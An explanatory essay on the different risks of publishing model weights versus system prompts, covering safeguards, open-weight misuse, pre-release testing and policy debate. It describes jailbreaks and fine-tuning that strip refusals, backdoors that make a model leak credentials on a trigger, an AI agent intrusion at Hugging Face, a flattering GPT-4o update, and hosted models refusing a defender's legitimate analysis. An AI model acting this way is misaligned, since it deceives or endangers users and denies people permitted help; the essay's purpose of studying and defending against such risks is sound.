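# Publishing Model Weights and Publishing System Prompts: How the Risks Differ and How to Decide What to Disclose

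## What can be disclosed about an AI system

A deployed AI system, such as a chatbot on a website, consists of a trained model, written instructions that steer it, filters, settings, code, data and documentation. Any part that a developer can disclose separately is an artefact. Most of the public argument is about two artefacts, model weights and system prompts. Model weights are the numbers that a model learns in training, and anyone who has them and the software to run them can run the model. A system prompt is text that the operator of a service places before the user's messages to tell the model how to behave.

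Developers can publish system prompts without publishing model weights, and vice versa. VentureBeat reported that in August 2024 Anthropic released the system prompts of its Claude chat apps but kept its weights, source code and training data private. A year later, OpenAI published the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), which documents two models whose weights anyone can download. The two decisions need separate reasoning because an operator can replace a published prompt the same day, but nobody can recall weights after others have copied them.

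*Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (Basdevant, François et al., 2024), a paper from a workshop convened by Mozilla and Columbia University, lists the parts of an AI system. Its "model stack" contains datasets, code and weights. Its "system stack" adds whatever turns a model into a product: system prompts, output settings, the interface and usage records, with hardware and infrastructure underneath.

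### One question, from keyboard to log

Suppose someone asks a chatbot which cleaning products should never be mixed. The chatbot is a hosted service, meaning people reach the model through the developer's website or application programming interface (API) while the weights stay on the developer's servers.

The service puts the question in a list of messages, each labeled by origin, and sends the list to the model. In OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), system messages come from OpenAI, developer messages from the company that built an application on OpenAI's model, user messages from the person typing, and tool messages from programs such as a web search. When messages conflict, the model should follow system messages over developer messages and developer messages over user messages. It should treat text from tools as information without authority. In everyday usage, "system prompt" covers both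 system and developer messages.

The contents of such a prompt are often mundane. In the Claude apps, it gives the model recent facts, such as the names of Anthropic's current products, and encourages habits such as discussing topics objectively, according to Anthropic's *System prompts*. Tool descriptions accompany the prompt and list the programs the model may call, what each one does and how to write a request to it. The person asking about bleach normally sees none of this and may not know it exists.

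An input filter then checks the question. The filter may be a blocklist of forbidden terms or a classifier (a model trained to sort text into categories). This question involves toxic gas, but a well-made filter lets it through while stopping a request for a nerve agent.

This is the first step that uses the weights. Software turns the messages into tokens (words or pieces of words) and uses the weights to compute an answer one token at a time. If the answer requires fresh information, the model writes a message to the search tool, the service runs the search and appends the result, and the model runs again. Some models also write out their reasoning before they answer. OpenAI shows users of its hosted models at most a summary of that reasoning, partly because it may contain content that breaks the company's policies and partly for competitive reasons. Anyone who runs the gpt-oss models can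 see the full reasoning.

An output filter checks the draft answer, the service displays it, and a log records the exchange. Slower checks use these records. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* describes how automated systems flag accounts or conversations, trained staff then assess them in context, and the company can withdraw a person's access.

| Artefact | Who can change it | How quickly |
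|---|---|---|
| System prompt and tool descriptions | The operator of the service | Within hours |
| Filters on input and output | The host | Within hours for a blocklist entry; longer for a classifier, which needs retraining |
| Weights on the host's servers | The developer | About a day to restore an earlier version; much longer to train a new one |
| Weights that someone has downloaded | Whoever holds the copy | At the holder's own pace, and the developer has no say |
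| Log and its retention settings | The host | At once, for later conversations |

OpenAI's response to a faulty GPT-4o update illustrates how long it can take to change a system prompt or a model's weights. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a model in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users and endorsed their doubts and impulses. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), staff edited the system prompt late on a Sunday night to reduce the worst effects. On Monday they began returning to the previous model, which took around 24 hours. The previous model's weights already existed, whereas new weights need training and testing. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in roughly a year.

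An operator can edit a prompt quickly and still get it wrong. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, the company added a line to the system prompt of Claude Code, its programming agent, on 16 April 2026 to cap the length of the model's messages. Several weeks of internal tests had shown no harm. After users complained, engineers investigated by removing lines from the prompt one by one and running a broader set of tests. In one of those tests, the cap lowered performance by 3%, and Anthropic removed the line on 20 April.

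### Weights, fine-tuning and model specs

The weights of the larger gpt-oss model consist of 116.8 billion parameters, most of them compressed to 4.25 bits each. They take up 60.8 GiB and can run on a single graphics processor with 80 GB of memory. The smaller model can run in 16 GB. Training the larger model took 2.1 million chip-hours on Nvidia H100s, but a person who downloads the weights doesn't have to repeat any of that work. The file contains only numbers, so someone who searched it for an instruction to refuse dangerous requests would not find one.

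Training sets those numbers in two stages. Pre-training on a very large body of text produces base weights. Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant. The developer first trains it on examples of good responses. The model then writes its own responses, a set of reward signals scores them, and training adjusts the weights to make high-scoring responses more likely. The choice of signals strongly affects the model's behaviour. OpenAI's early assessment of the flattery episode was that a new signal, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, had helped weaken the main signal that limited flattery.

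Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model, by its developer or by anyone else who has the weights. It can add abilities, such as fluency in a specialist field, or change behaviour, including whether the model refuses requests. The result is either a new set of weights or an adapter, a small file of additional weights used with the original ones. Basdevant and colleagues also list snapshots saved partway through training, compressed versions, and the weights of the reward models that score responses. A promise to "publish the weights" is therefore incomplete unless the developer says which weights it will publish.

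A model spec is a document in which a developer states the values and behaviour it tries to train into a model. It is easy to confuse with a system prompt, since both describe how a model should act, but a system prompt is given to the model in each conversation and takes effect at once. The spec is a training target written mainly for human readers, and editing it may not change the model's behaviour until later training. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) states that the spec usually aims zero to three months ahead of the models' current behaviour and that the models do not yet fully match it. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) record an update to the spec on 18 August. A published spec shows what the developer intends, but finding out what a particular product does also requires the prompt, the settings and some testing.

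### Two kinds of configuration file

"Configuration file" can mean two things with little in common, and a policy that treats them alike will go wrong on one of them.

The first is a small technical file distributed with the weights so that software can load them. The 116.8 billion numbers in gpt-oss-120b's weights are useless without a description of how they fit together. That description would include the model's 36 layers, the 128 "experts" (sub-networks) in each layer, of which the model uses four for any given token, and the vocabulary of 201,088 tokens. The model card lists these values. A developer who publishes weights has to supply such values in some form, along with the message format the model learned in training, so disclosing them hardly requires a separate decision.

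The second kind covers the deployment settings of a service or an agent: which tools it may call, what its filters block, how long the model reasons before it answers, and standing instructions such as those in a CLAUDE.md file, which Claude Code reads when it works on a project. These settings can noticeably change a product without any change to the weights. On 4 March 2026, Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort in Claude Code from high to medium to reduce delays. Users found the product less intelligent, and the company reversed the change on 7 April. The API was unaffected because the default was a setting in Claude Code.

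The same kind of choice can be a setting in one AI system and part of the prompt in another. Claude Code passes reasoning effort to the model's API as a parameter, while in gpt-oss a few words in the system prompt set it. If a developer publishes its prompts but not its settings, whether it discloses such a choice may therefore depend on where its engineers put it.

### Safeguards in the model and safeguards in the service

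An in-model safeguard is a protection trained into the weights, such as refusal. OpenAI post-trained the gpt-oss models to decline a wide range of requests. It also filtered hazardous biosecurity material out of the pre-training data so that the models would have less of it to repeat. Anyone who downloads the weights also gets these protections.

A service-level safeguard is a protection that the host runs around the model, such as filters, monitoring or account bans. Safety rules in the system prompt also count, since they depend on the model obeying them but are not part of the weights. Downloading the weights provides none of these safeguards. The gpt-oss model card warns that businesses may have to build extra safeguards to match those in OpenAI's hosted products. OpenAI called the document a "model card" instead of its usual "system card" because other people would be building and running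 the systems.

Hosted services combine safeguards trained into the model with safeguards in the surrounding system. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes three layers of protection for a model that the company rated as critically capable in cyberattack: trained refusals, then system-level classifiers, then detection after the fact. Astra refused 91.5% of attempts in OpenAI's own jailbreak tests, which try to trick the model into helping with disallowed cyber requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. That leaves roughly one in twelve for the outer layers to catch, and those layers can use information that no set of weights contains. For instance, OpenAI applies stricter limits to accounts that it judges to be higher risk, which only a host that keeps accounts can do. Basdevant and colleagues argue more generally that safety measures are better understood as an attribute of the system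 than of the model, because a model lacks the context to judge how someone will use its answer.

Justin Cappos, a professor of cybersecurity at New York University, told CBS News, in *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, that with an open-weight model "those safeguards are gone". This is true of service-level safeguards as soon as somebody runs a copy elsewhere, but in-model safeguards remain until the holder defeats them, by fine-tuning or other means. The case for or against a release depends heavily on how much work that takes, which has to be determined by testing.

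### Open-weight and open-source

An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, whether or not its code and training data are public. Journalists and companies often call such models "open source", which implies that their code and training data are public too. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) observes that most open models are only open-weight, because their developers do not release the training code and data.

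The looser term persists partly because the software definition does not carry over well to models. Open-source software gives people the source code, the form in which a programmer would want to change the program. For a model, the equivalent is unclear. Basdevant and colleagues ask whether it is the dataset, from which one could in principle retrain the model, or the weights, which most people actually modify. A permissive licence does not settle the question. OpenAI released gpt-oss under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source software licence, but its model card describes the training data only in outline (text, trillions of tokens, with a focus on science, coding and general knowledge). The Allen Institute for AI released much more with OLMo, including full datasets, training and evaluation code, logs and more than 500 intermediate snapshots.

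The difference between gpt-oss and OLMo matters a lot to someone who wants to reproduce or audit a model, but much less to someone worried about misuse, because the weights are enough to run and fine-tune a model. Several levels of access lie between keeping everything on the host's servers and publishing all of it.

### The decision as four questions

The full set of choices about disclosure is a developer's transparency scope. Each choice in it has to answer four questions:

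1. Which artefact? "The model" is too vague, given that base weights, fine-tuned weights, prompts, filter rules and specs are all separate items.
2. For whom? The recipients might be the public, paying customers, outside researchers, a safety institute or a regulator.
3. When? Disclosure can come before launch, at launch, after a delay, or in steps with a check before each.
4. With what removed? A developer might strike a line from a prompt, leave the thresholds out of a filter file, or withhold an ability from the version of the weights that it publishes.

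## What publishing weights gives away

Once a developer puts a model's weights on a public site, anyone can study the model, change it, pass it on and run it without sending their data to someone else. The developer can no longer withdraw the model, see who uses it or stop people from removing its trained refusals. These benefits and the loss of control both come from strangers having working copies, so a developer can't choose one without the other.

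### Copies stay in circulation

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) compares two OpenAI releases from 2025. OpenAI could undo an update that made GPT-4o flatter users because the model ran on its own servers. It had no way to recall gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than 3 million times a month from Hugging Face, a popular site for sharing models. Download counts overstate the number of users, since one company's servers may fetch the same file many times. But a recall would fail even with far fewer downloads, because anyone with a copy can make more.

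According to Transformer's December 2025 newsletter issue *The problem with DeepSeek*, people discovered only after the release of the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5 that it could generate child sexual abuse material. The model was eventually withdrawn, but copies still circulated widely.

Ending official access can still make a model much harder to get, as Casper and colleagues accept, and a casual user may give up when the usual link stops working. But withdrawal has the least effect on the people who most need stopping, because somebody who wants the model for the ability that led to its withdrawal will keep looking.

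A developer who finds a flaw in published weights can release a corrected version, but each holder decides whether to install it. A company that has fine-tuned the old version would have to repeat that work on the new one, so it may keep using the old one.

### Filters and monitoring stay with the host

Service-level safeguards run on the host's servers, so they are not included when a developer publishes the weights. The developer can publish its filters alongside the weights, which Casper and colleagues think can be very valuable, but anyone who runs the model on their own machine can switch those filters off with almost no effort.

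The developer also stops seeing what people do with the model. According to CBS News, Anthropic banned and reported accounts that had used Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development, and used what it learned to strengthen its safeguards. It could do this because the requests passed through its own systems. If the same people had run an open-weight model on their own hardware, its developer would probably never have known.

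The same article also describes how Mindgard, a company that looks for weaknesses in AI systems, spent a week getting Kimi 2.6, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, to produce dangerous material, including recipes for chemical weapons. Closed models have such weaknesses too, and Mindgard's founder, Peter Garraghan, regards jailbreaks as common and fairly easy, but the developer of a closed model can apply a fix for all its users. Mindgard alerted Moonshot and had no reply. Even if Moonshot had acted promptly, it could have fixed only its own service and later versions of the weights.

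Many businesses use open-weight models through a hosting company, which can log requests and close accounts much as OpenAI can. But the developer doesn't choose the host, and someone with bad intentions can choose one that doesn't monitor use, or run the model themselves. According to Inc. Russia, DeepSeek, a Chinese developer known for open weights, cites this loss of control as a reason to assess the release of weights separately from hosted access.

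An organisation that runs an open-weight model therefore takes over work that a provider would otherwise do. Microsoft and NVIDIA give businesses joint guidance on this, according to Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises*. They list 30 types of risk under five headings: bias, content, data protection, cybersecurity and the way people interact with AI. Because new weights may arrive long after a new threat, they advise organisations to keep controls they can change quickly, such as input filters, rate limits and human oversight.

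Microsoft and NVIDIA also argue that openness alone does not determine a system's risk, which depends on how the system is used and what safeguards surround the model. This is fair for a bank that runs a model for its own staff and has every reason to add filters, but it gives little reassurance about a user whose purpose is to avoid them.

Responsibility also gets harder to trace. One group may fine-tune a published model, a second may combine it with another model, and a third may host the result in a different country. Casper and colleagues point out that any of them can introduce harmful behaviour, and that outsiders will then struggle to work out who did.

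### Holders can change the model itself

In-model safeguards come with the weights, but whoever holds the weights can remove them, because a trained refusal is a pattern in the weights and the holder can edit it. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, noted in its July 2026 assessment of GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, that people who host an open-weight model themselves can get around its safeguards, however well those safeguards resist trick prompts. Casper and colleagues conclude that enough fine-tuning can undo any model's safeguards, so protective training can at most make them more laborious to remove.

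So far, safeguards have not made hostile fine-tuning very difficult. In a November talk, *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, Casper (2025) estimated that the best protections added after pre-training withstand a few dozen steps of it, or a couple of hundred at most. A step is one small adjustment of the weights, and ordinary fine-tuning often takes hundreds or thousands. In research that Casper took part in, removing hazardous biology from the pre-training data did about ten times better.

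Fine-tuning can also weaken safeguards by accident. A hospital that fine-tunes a model to write better discharge letters may end up with one that refuses fewer dangerous requests. Microsoft and NVIDIA warn that this can happen without hurting the model's performance on its tasks. The hospital would then have no obvious reason to suspect a problem.

Fine-tuning can also add abilities, but this is usually harder than removing a refusal, which only uncovers what the model has already learned. Adding an ability requires suitable training material and the skill to use it. Filtering the pre-training data leaves less to uncover, but the results vary. Casper and colleagues cite research in which filtering greatly reduced what models knew about biological risks, and another study in which one form of filtering was ineffective on gpt-oss. They write that it is still unclear whether filtering can limit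 hacking ability, because offensive and defensive skills are so closely intertwined.

People strip published models of their safeguards and share the results. Casper searched Hugging Face for two words that uploaders use to label such models and found about 7,000 that had been explicitly fine-tuned to lack safeguards. CBS News reported that in 2026 a search for just one of those words returned more than 8,000. These search counts probably include many variants of the same few models, and they don't measure how many people use the models or why. A novelist, for example, might want one to write a villain's scenes that other models refuse to write. Still, someone who wants a model without refusals can download one without knowing how to make it.

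### Harm so far and harm to come

The clearest harm from open-weight models so far comes from image generators. Casper and colleagues report that modified open-weight models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material, citing the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that works against such material, and other sources. In his talk, Casper relayed the charity's explanation that offenders can run these models offline on their own devices, where there is little chance to moderate content or detect the crime. A hosted service could have blocked requests and closed accounts.

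There is less evidence of harm from text models. Transformer reported in December 2025 that there were few concrete examples of people using DeepSeek's models to cause serious harm, apart from some reported cyberattacks. In August 2026, researchers at the security company Dream found that attackers had used open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). But an "open-source agent" may be freely available software that uses a model with closed weights, so the attack did not necessarily depend on open weights.

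A short list of known cases is also less reassuring than it seems. A company that hosts a model may notice misuse and report it, but often nobody is there to notice when someone misuses a private copy. Investigators who later find the damage may not be able to tell which model the person used.

Researchers can more easily measure what a model is willing to do. In a pilot published in July 2026, counter-terrorism specialists asked 27 models, 23 of them open-weight, for help with terrorism and graded nearly 2,500 answers. Around a third of the answers gave real assistance beyond what an ordinary web search would return. A closed model and an open-weight model ranked safest, so openness did not separate the safer models from the others. But the sample included two models whose safety training third parties had removed, and these complied with 89% and 100% of the requests.

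The specialists in the pilot made each request as a single question with no follow-up, and they tested only 26 of the 152 kinds of misuse on their list. They expect persistent users to get more out of the models than they did. But someone with a usable answer would still have much more to do to complete an attack, and the pilot did not measure how much.

Results on tests of hacking ability have changed quickly. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, a study for Anthropic, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report that the successor to GLM-5.2 can build complete software exploits on its own. They also report that simple techniques got past its safeguards in 64% to 100% of attempts but failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, GLM's developer, so the comparison with Claude calls for caution.

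*Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 produced a working exploit in 50 of 410 attempts on a set of known flaws in Chrome's V8 engine, compared with 56 for Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic had released only to selected users. A smaller version of GLM-5.3 combined two publicly known flaws into an exploit with 20 minutes of human attention and $20.40 of computing. Anthropic ran all of this in isolated test environments, so the results show what an attacker could do with the model but not whether any attacker has done it.

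Other results point to a smaller threat. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* describes a July 2026 test of Kimi K3, another leading Chinese open-weight model, run jointly by US and UK government institutes. Kimi K3 failed to run code of the attacker's choice, the most severe outcome, on any of 41 tasks, while the best closed models averaged 20 with their safeguards off. The GLM-5.3 results came two months later from a different tester, so the two sets of numbers are hard to compare directly. Together they suggest that open-weight models vary a great deal, and that a reassuring result for one may not hold for the next. The UK's AISI estimated that open-weight models lag closed ones by four to seven months on cyber tasks.

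Mass-casualty biological attacks with the help of an open-weight model remain hypothetical. *Open Questions On Open Weights*, an August 2026 essay from Astral Codex Ten, gives some reasons for calm. It notes that most bioterrorists have been incompetent and that the median death toll among the non-state incidents on Wikipedia's list is zero. It predicts that AI will make small attacks slightly worse before it makes large ones possible, and that governments will impose restrictions after the first deaths. But it concedes that attempts may be so rare, and AI progress so fast, that no small attack comes first as a warning.

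His argument is also weak because a clampdown after the first attack could stop later releases but would leave the models already published in circulation. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* raises a related concern, that the dangers of open-weight models may become clear only after a major misuse. Waiting for evidence is sensible when a developer can reverse its decision. Because it can't reverse the publication of weights, it needs more of the evidence beforehand, including an estimate of the marginal risk.

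### What openness makes possible

Open weights helped Hugging Face respond to a security breach in July 2026. An autonomous system of AI agents had broken into part of its infrastructure, and the company wanted to use AI models to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the attacker. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), its staff first tried leading hosted models, which Fortune (2026) identified as Anthropic's Opus and Fable. The providers' safeguards blocked the requests, which contained real attack commands, because they could not distinguish a defender from an attacker.

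Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers and did in hours what it says would usually take days. The attacker's data and the credentials it contained never left the company. OpenAI later said that its own models had driven the attack, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable model it had not yet released. Keeping those models' weights closed had not protected Hugging Face.

The case is good evidence that defenders sometimes need a capable model that no provider can block, but weaker evidence that everyone needs one. Hugging Face wrote that the episode was not an argument against safeguards on hosted models, and it advised defenders to have a vetted model ready on their own infrastructure before an incident. A provider might instead give known defenders special access. Fasano and colleagues report that Anthropic did this with Claude Mythos Preview, and that the chosen defenders found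 more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. Special access would have solved Hugging Face's first problem, the refusals, but Hugging Face would still have had to send the attacker's data to an outside provider.

Privacy matters outside emergencies too. A hospital or law firm can run an open-weight model on records it could not send to an outside company. Astral Codex Ten argues more broadly that people can truly own a model only if they hold its weights. A company can change the rules of a hosted model or end access to it, and according to the essay, this will matter a lot if people come to depend on AI for most of what they do.

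Outside researchers need weights for experiments that hosted services seldom allow, such as examining a model's internal workings or measuring how well its safeguards survive fine-tuning. Casper and colleagues credit the release of DeepSeek R1 with enabling independent safety research on a model close to the frontier. In *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems*, AISI also credits open-weight systems with allowing widespread adversarial testing and decreasing market concentration. Much of what researchers know about removing safeguards from open-weight models comes from research that open weights made possible.

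The effect on competition shows up in prices. Revolut, a British financial company, moved 2,000 engineers from Claude and OpenAI's Codex to Chinese open-weight models and says its coding costs fell by 90%, according to Cybernews' *Open-weight AI models test cybersecurity defenses*. That is one company's own figure, but in a Capgemini survey, nearly six in ten senior executives at large companies planned to use more of these cheaper models over the next year.

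### The July 2026 letter and Anthropic's reply

A public dispute over these benefits and risks began when Moonshot introduced Kimi K3, which performed nearly as well as leading US models at a fraction of the cost. The Trump administration considered action against open models, including sanctions on Chinese laboratories, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). On 24 July, 25 companies and organisations, including Microsoft, Meta and Hugging Face, signed Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter against restrictions. Microsoft (2026), which also hosts the letter, counted more than 270 signatories by 3 August. OpenAI, Google and Amazon had joined, but Anthropic had not.

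The signatories argue that open weights let organisations build on advanced models without training their own, create competition among AI companies and free customers from dependence on one provider. They concede that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", because the developer loses control and modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. But they reject prohibition, and argue that defenders need models comparable to those that attackers use and that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure. They also expect safety to improve when more people can examine models and develop safeguards.

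Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, answered in a statement the company published on 27 July. He wrote that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open-weight models and called those without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He argued that banning US businesses from using Chinese models would do nothing about misuse, because criminals and terrorists are unlikely to be operating as legitimate US businesses. He supported limits on chip sales to China, action against the large-scale copying of models through their outputs, and mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

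Both sides accept that nobody can take back published weights, and both oppose a blanket ban. Amodei disputes two of the letter's claims: that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop, and that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He thinks the opposite is at least as likely. His example is biology, where an attacker might quickly turn a virus into a weapon with widely available materials, while vaccines and other defences would take years to reach everyone.

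Amodei has the better argument on this point. The letter's case for defence comes from software, where a team that finds a flaw can often repair it within days. The Hugging Face episode supports that case, but neither the letter nor the episode gives much reason to expect the same in biology. A developer should therefore assess the balance between attack and defence separately for each dangerous ability, since a model could be worth publishing for its effect on one field but not on another.

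The practical effect of Amodei's position is less clear. Astral Codex Ten calls the statement ambiguous because it supports open-weight models without dangerous capabilities, while the industry expects open-weight models to acquire dangerous hacking skills within a year. If models that failed mandatory tests had to stay closed, the tests would restrict the most capable open releases. Cato Institute's *Open Source AI May Be a Solution, Not a Threat* argues that government restrictions threaten innovation and liberty more than open models threaten security. That claim compares projected harms from restrictions with harms from open models that, outside image generation, are also mostly projected.

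The companies involved have commercial interests in this issue. Nvidia sells chips that people use to run open-weight models, and Anthropic sells access to closed ones. OpenAI also sells access to closed models, but it signed the letter.

### Weights can be tested but not read

Published weights are harder to inspect than open-source software. A programmer can read source code and may find a malicious line in it, but no known method reliably translates weights into a list of what the model will do. A system prompt is easier to inspect than weights because it is ordinary text.

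Security researchers have exploited this gap with backdoors, hidden behaviours that appear only when the model meets a particular trigger. Help Net Security reported in 2026 that ProjectDiscovery, a security company, had used a public dataset and a rented graphics processor to put a backdoor into Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Alibaba. When the researchers ran the altered model in Codex CLI, OpenAI's programming tool, and the trigger appeared, the model handed over the project's credentials. They warned that almost nothing in a typical company's systems would detect this.

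Pillar Security and Fujitsu Research of Europe planted a backdoor in a different way, through the built-in memory that some newer models use to retrieve what they have learned. They changed about 0.02% of the model's parameters. Both findings show that people can have a model's weights, and even use the model normally, without knowing what someone trained it to do. The findings come from controlled research and do not show that criminals have spread such models.

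A tester can ask a model thousands of questions and still miss a backdoor, because the model behaves normally until it encounters a trigger that the tester doesn't know. Microsoft and NVIDIA therefore advise businesses to establish where a file came from before testing how it behaves. The publisher can sign the weights cryptographically so that a recipient can confirm that nobody has altered them since. If there is no signature, the two companies recommend recording the file's integrity as an open risk.

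A signature lets recipients detect tampering that happens after the developer signs the model, but not hidden behaviour that the developer trained into it. Researchers at F5 Labs, a security research group, point out that outsiders usually can't check the training data for signs of such behaviour either.

This limits but does not refute the letter's argument that openness makes AI more secure. Mazin Gilbert of the Agentic AI Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation, told Cybernews that everyone can see the vulnerabilities in open models and that this also lets people fix them. That is true of flaws that somebody has found. People with the weights can run more tests than a hosted service would permit, including tests of the model's internal workings, so they have a better chance of finding a flaw, but they still have to look for it. The developer is in much the same position before a release,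 except that it knows what training data it used and has to search before anyone else has a copy.

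## How to test a model before its weights are published

A good test result for a hosted service does not show that the model's weights are safe to publish, because the result depends partly on filters and account checks that stay with the host and on refusals that other people can remove. The developer has to find out what the model could do after those people modify it.

OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss show how much further training can change a model's score. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes a written test on the stages of creating a biological threat, on which human experts score about 20%. The model that OpenAI meant to publish scored zero because it refused to answer. A copy trained to comply, and to do better at biology, scored above the experts.

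The difference in dangerous capability between a model with safeguards and the same model without them probably grows with the model's size. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence for this. Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation, wrote the framework with Z.ai, the company behind GLM-5.3.

In a proper test, the tester removes everything the host would add, estimates the most capable version a skilled adversary could make, compares that version with what people can already get, and then decides whether to publish the weights.

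### Removing safeguards and choosing an adversary

The tester first runs the model with no filters, no monitoring and no safety rules in the system prompt, and allows as many attempts as an attacker would make. Anything that makes the model more useful, such as web search or programming tools, should stay, because an attacker would add it.

Questioning the bare model is still not enough. Che, Casper and colleagues point out in *Model tampering attacks enable more rigorous evaluations of LLM capabilities* that such tests give only a lower bound on the worst a model can do. The tester may not have found the right question, and no question reveals how the model would behave after somebody changed its weights. The tester therefore has to change them too, and AISI calls worst-case tests with hostile fine-tuning a crucial step for open-weight releases. Tse and colleagues want tests to cover not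 only fine-tuning but also the other changes an adversary can make, which include editing weights directly, merging the model with another one and compressing it.

How hard the tester should try depends on the adversary. Tse and colleagues describe four kinds. Ordinary users rely on published tricks, skilled developers can fine-tune on a single machine, professional teams can retrain the whole model and build an agent around it, and well-resourced actors have data and computing power comparable to the developer's. The strongest adversaries matter even though they are few, because once one of them uploads a model stripped of its safeguards, ordinary users can download it.

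In many evaluations, testers never state which adversary they assume, according to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026), a master's project at Tsinghua University. Zhang proposes that testers specify the adversary's technical skill, knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time before testing, much as medical researchers write an analysis plan before a trial. A developer that has committed to these assumptions can't dismiss a worrying score afterwards by deciding that only an implausibly strong attacker could have achieved it.

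Tests with altered weights show what one team could extract with its own data, tools and time. Tse and colleagues write that these tests give a tighter upper bound on what an adversary could extract, but a better team might extract more, so the result is not a true upper bound. Zhang quotes David Krueger, a machine-learning professor, who told the Canadian House of Commons in February 2026 that current tests can show that an AI system is dangerous but not that it is safe.

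### OpenAI's test of gpt-oss

Before publishing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI asked whether adversaries could fine-tune the larger model to reach "High" capability in biology and chemistry or in cybersecurity, and whether releasing it would significantly advance the biological capabilities of open models. In biology, "High" means that a model can give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats.

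Wallace and colleagues assumed an adversary who had technical expertise, good training infrastructure and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but could not build a comparable model from scratch. They first used OpenAI's own training methods to make a version that almost never refused requests and was otherwise about as capable as the original. They then trained further versions to be as capable as possible in biology or cybersecurity. They described their methods only in outline and did not publish the altered weights.

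The researchers compared these versions with OpenAI's closed model o3, which the company had judged below High in both fields. In biology, they used a version of o3 that did not refuse requests, to approximate what an adversary might get by tricking the public version, and also tested three open-weight models: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

The altered gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's own biology tests and did worse than o3 on the rest. It was generally the strongest of the open models, though often by a small margin. On most tests, at least one other open model scored at or near the level of the unaltered gpt-oss. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, helped run four more tests, on which the altered model did about as well as o3 and roughly 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1. The altered model was worse than human experts at finding mistakes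 in laboratory protocols.

Extra training made little difference in cybersecurity. The researchers used "capture the flag" puzzles, in which the player breaks into a deliberately vulnerable system to find hidden text. Scores on the professional-level puzzles rose slightly, but within the margin of error. In simulated computer networks, where an attacker must chain many steps, every model failed every task unless it had hints. The researchers estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve three quarters of the professional set. Someone searching source code offline might be able to make that many attempts, but someone trying to stay unnoticed on a live system probably couldn't.

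OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the work and concluded that the altered model had not reached High in either field. Wallace and colleagues thought the release would advance the biological capabilities of open models slightly at most. They say their results contributed to the decision to publish, as did threat models and the available safeguards.

The study's comparison with other open models is conservative in one respect, because the team altered only its own model. The same treatment would presumably have raised its rivals' scores, so the results may exaggerate how much gpt-oss stood out. The study's worst-case estimate is weaker. The researchers acknowledge that their training data were limited, their tools were simple, and they did not try restoring the biology documents that OpenAI had filtered out of pre-training. OpenAI was also judging its own product, although SecureBio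 provided some outside evidence.

The cybersecurity results were soon out of date. In August 2025, every model that the team had evaluated was well below High. A year later, GLM-5.3 was producing working exploits for Chrome. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* listed working exploits for six Firefox releases, which the model had built from security fixes that were already public but not yet shipped to users. The procedure from 2025 is still usable, but anyone repeating it needs new comparison models and harder tests.

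### Few developers test this way

*Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), a study for the US research organisation RAND, argues that existing evaluation practices, mostly designed for closed models, miss risks that come with publishing weights. It proposes four "proportional evaluation" approaches, PE1 to PE4. Of the 37 open-weight model families it reviewed, released between the start of 2025 and April 2026, only one met all four and most met none.

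The researchers set this standard themselves, so a developer that misses part of it was not necessarily careless, though meeting none of it is harder to excuse. Some developers may test more than they report. Casper, who also worked on the RAND study, said in his talk that there was little consistent, reliable reporting on what developers do, and that tests with altered weights had a large "adoption gap".

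Part of the reason is the computing needed for fine-tuning, which Casper and colleagues note makes such tests especially difficult to run across many models. Governments do not necessarily test these models either. The Trump administration's voluntary safety review apparently excludes open-weight models, according to an opinion piece in Tech Policy Press. A developer that wants an outside check may have to arrange one itself.

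### Comparing the model with what already exists

Once the tester has a worst-case version, the next question is how much harm its release would add. This is the marginal risk, which is the expected harm with the release minus the expected harm without it:

$$\text{marginal risk} = E[\text{harm} \mid \text{release}] - E[\text{harm} \mid \text{no release}]$$

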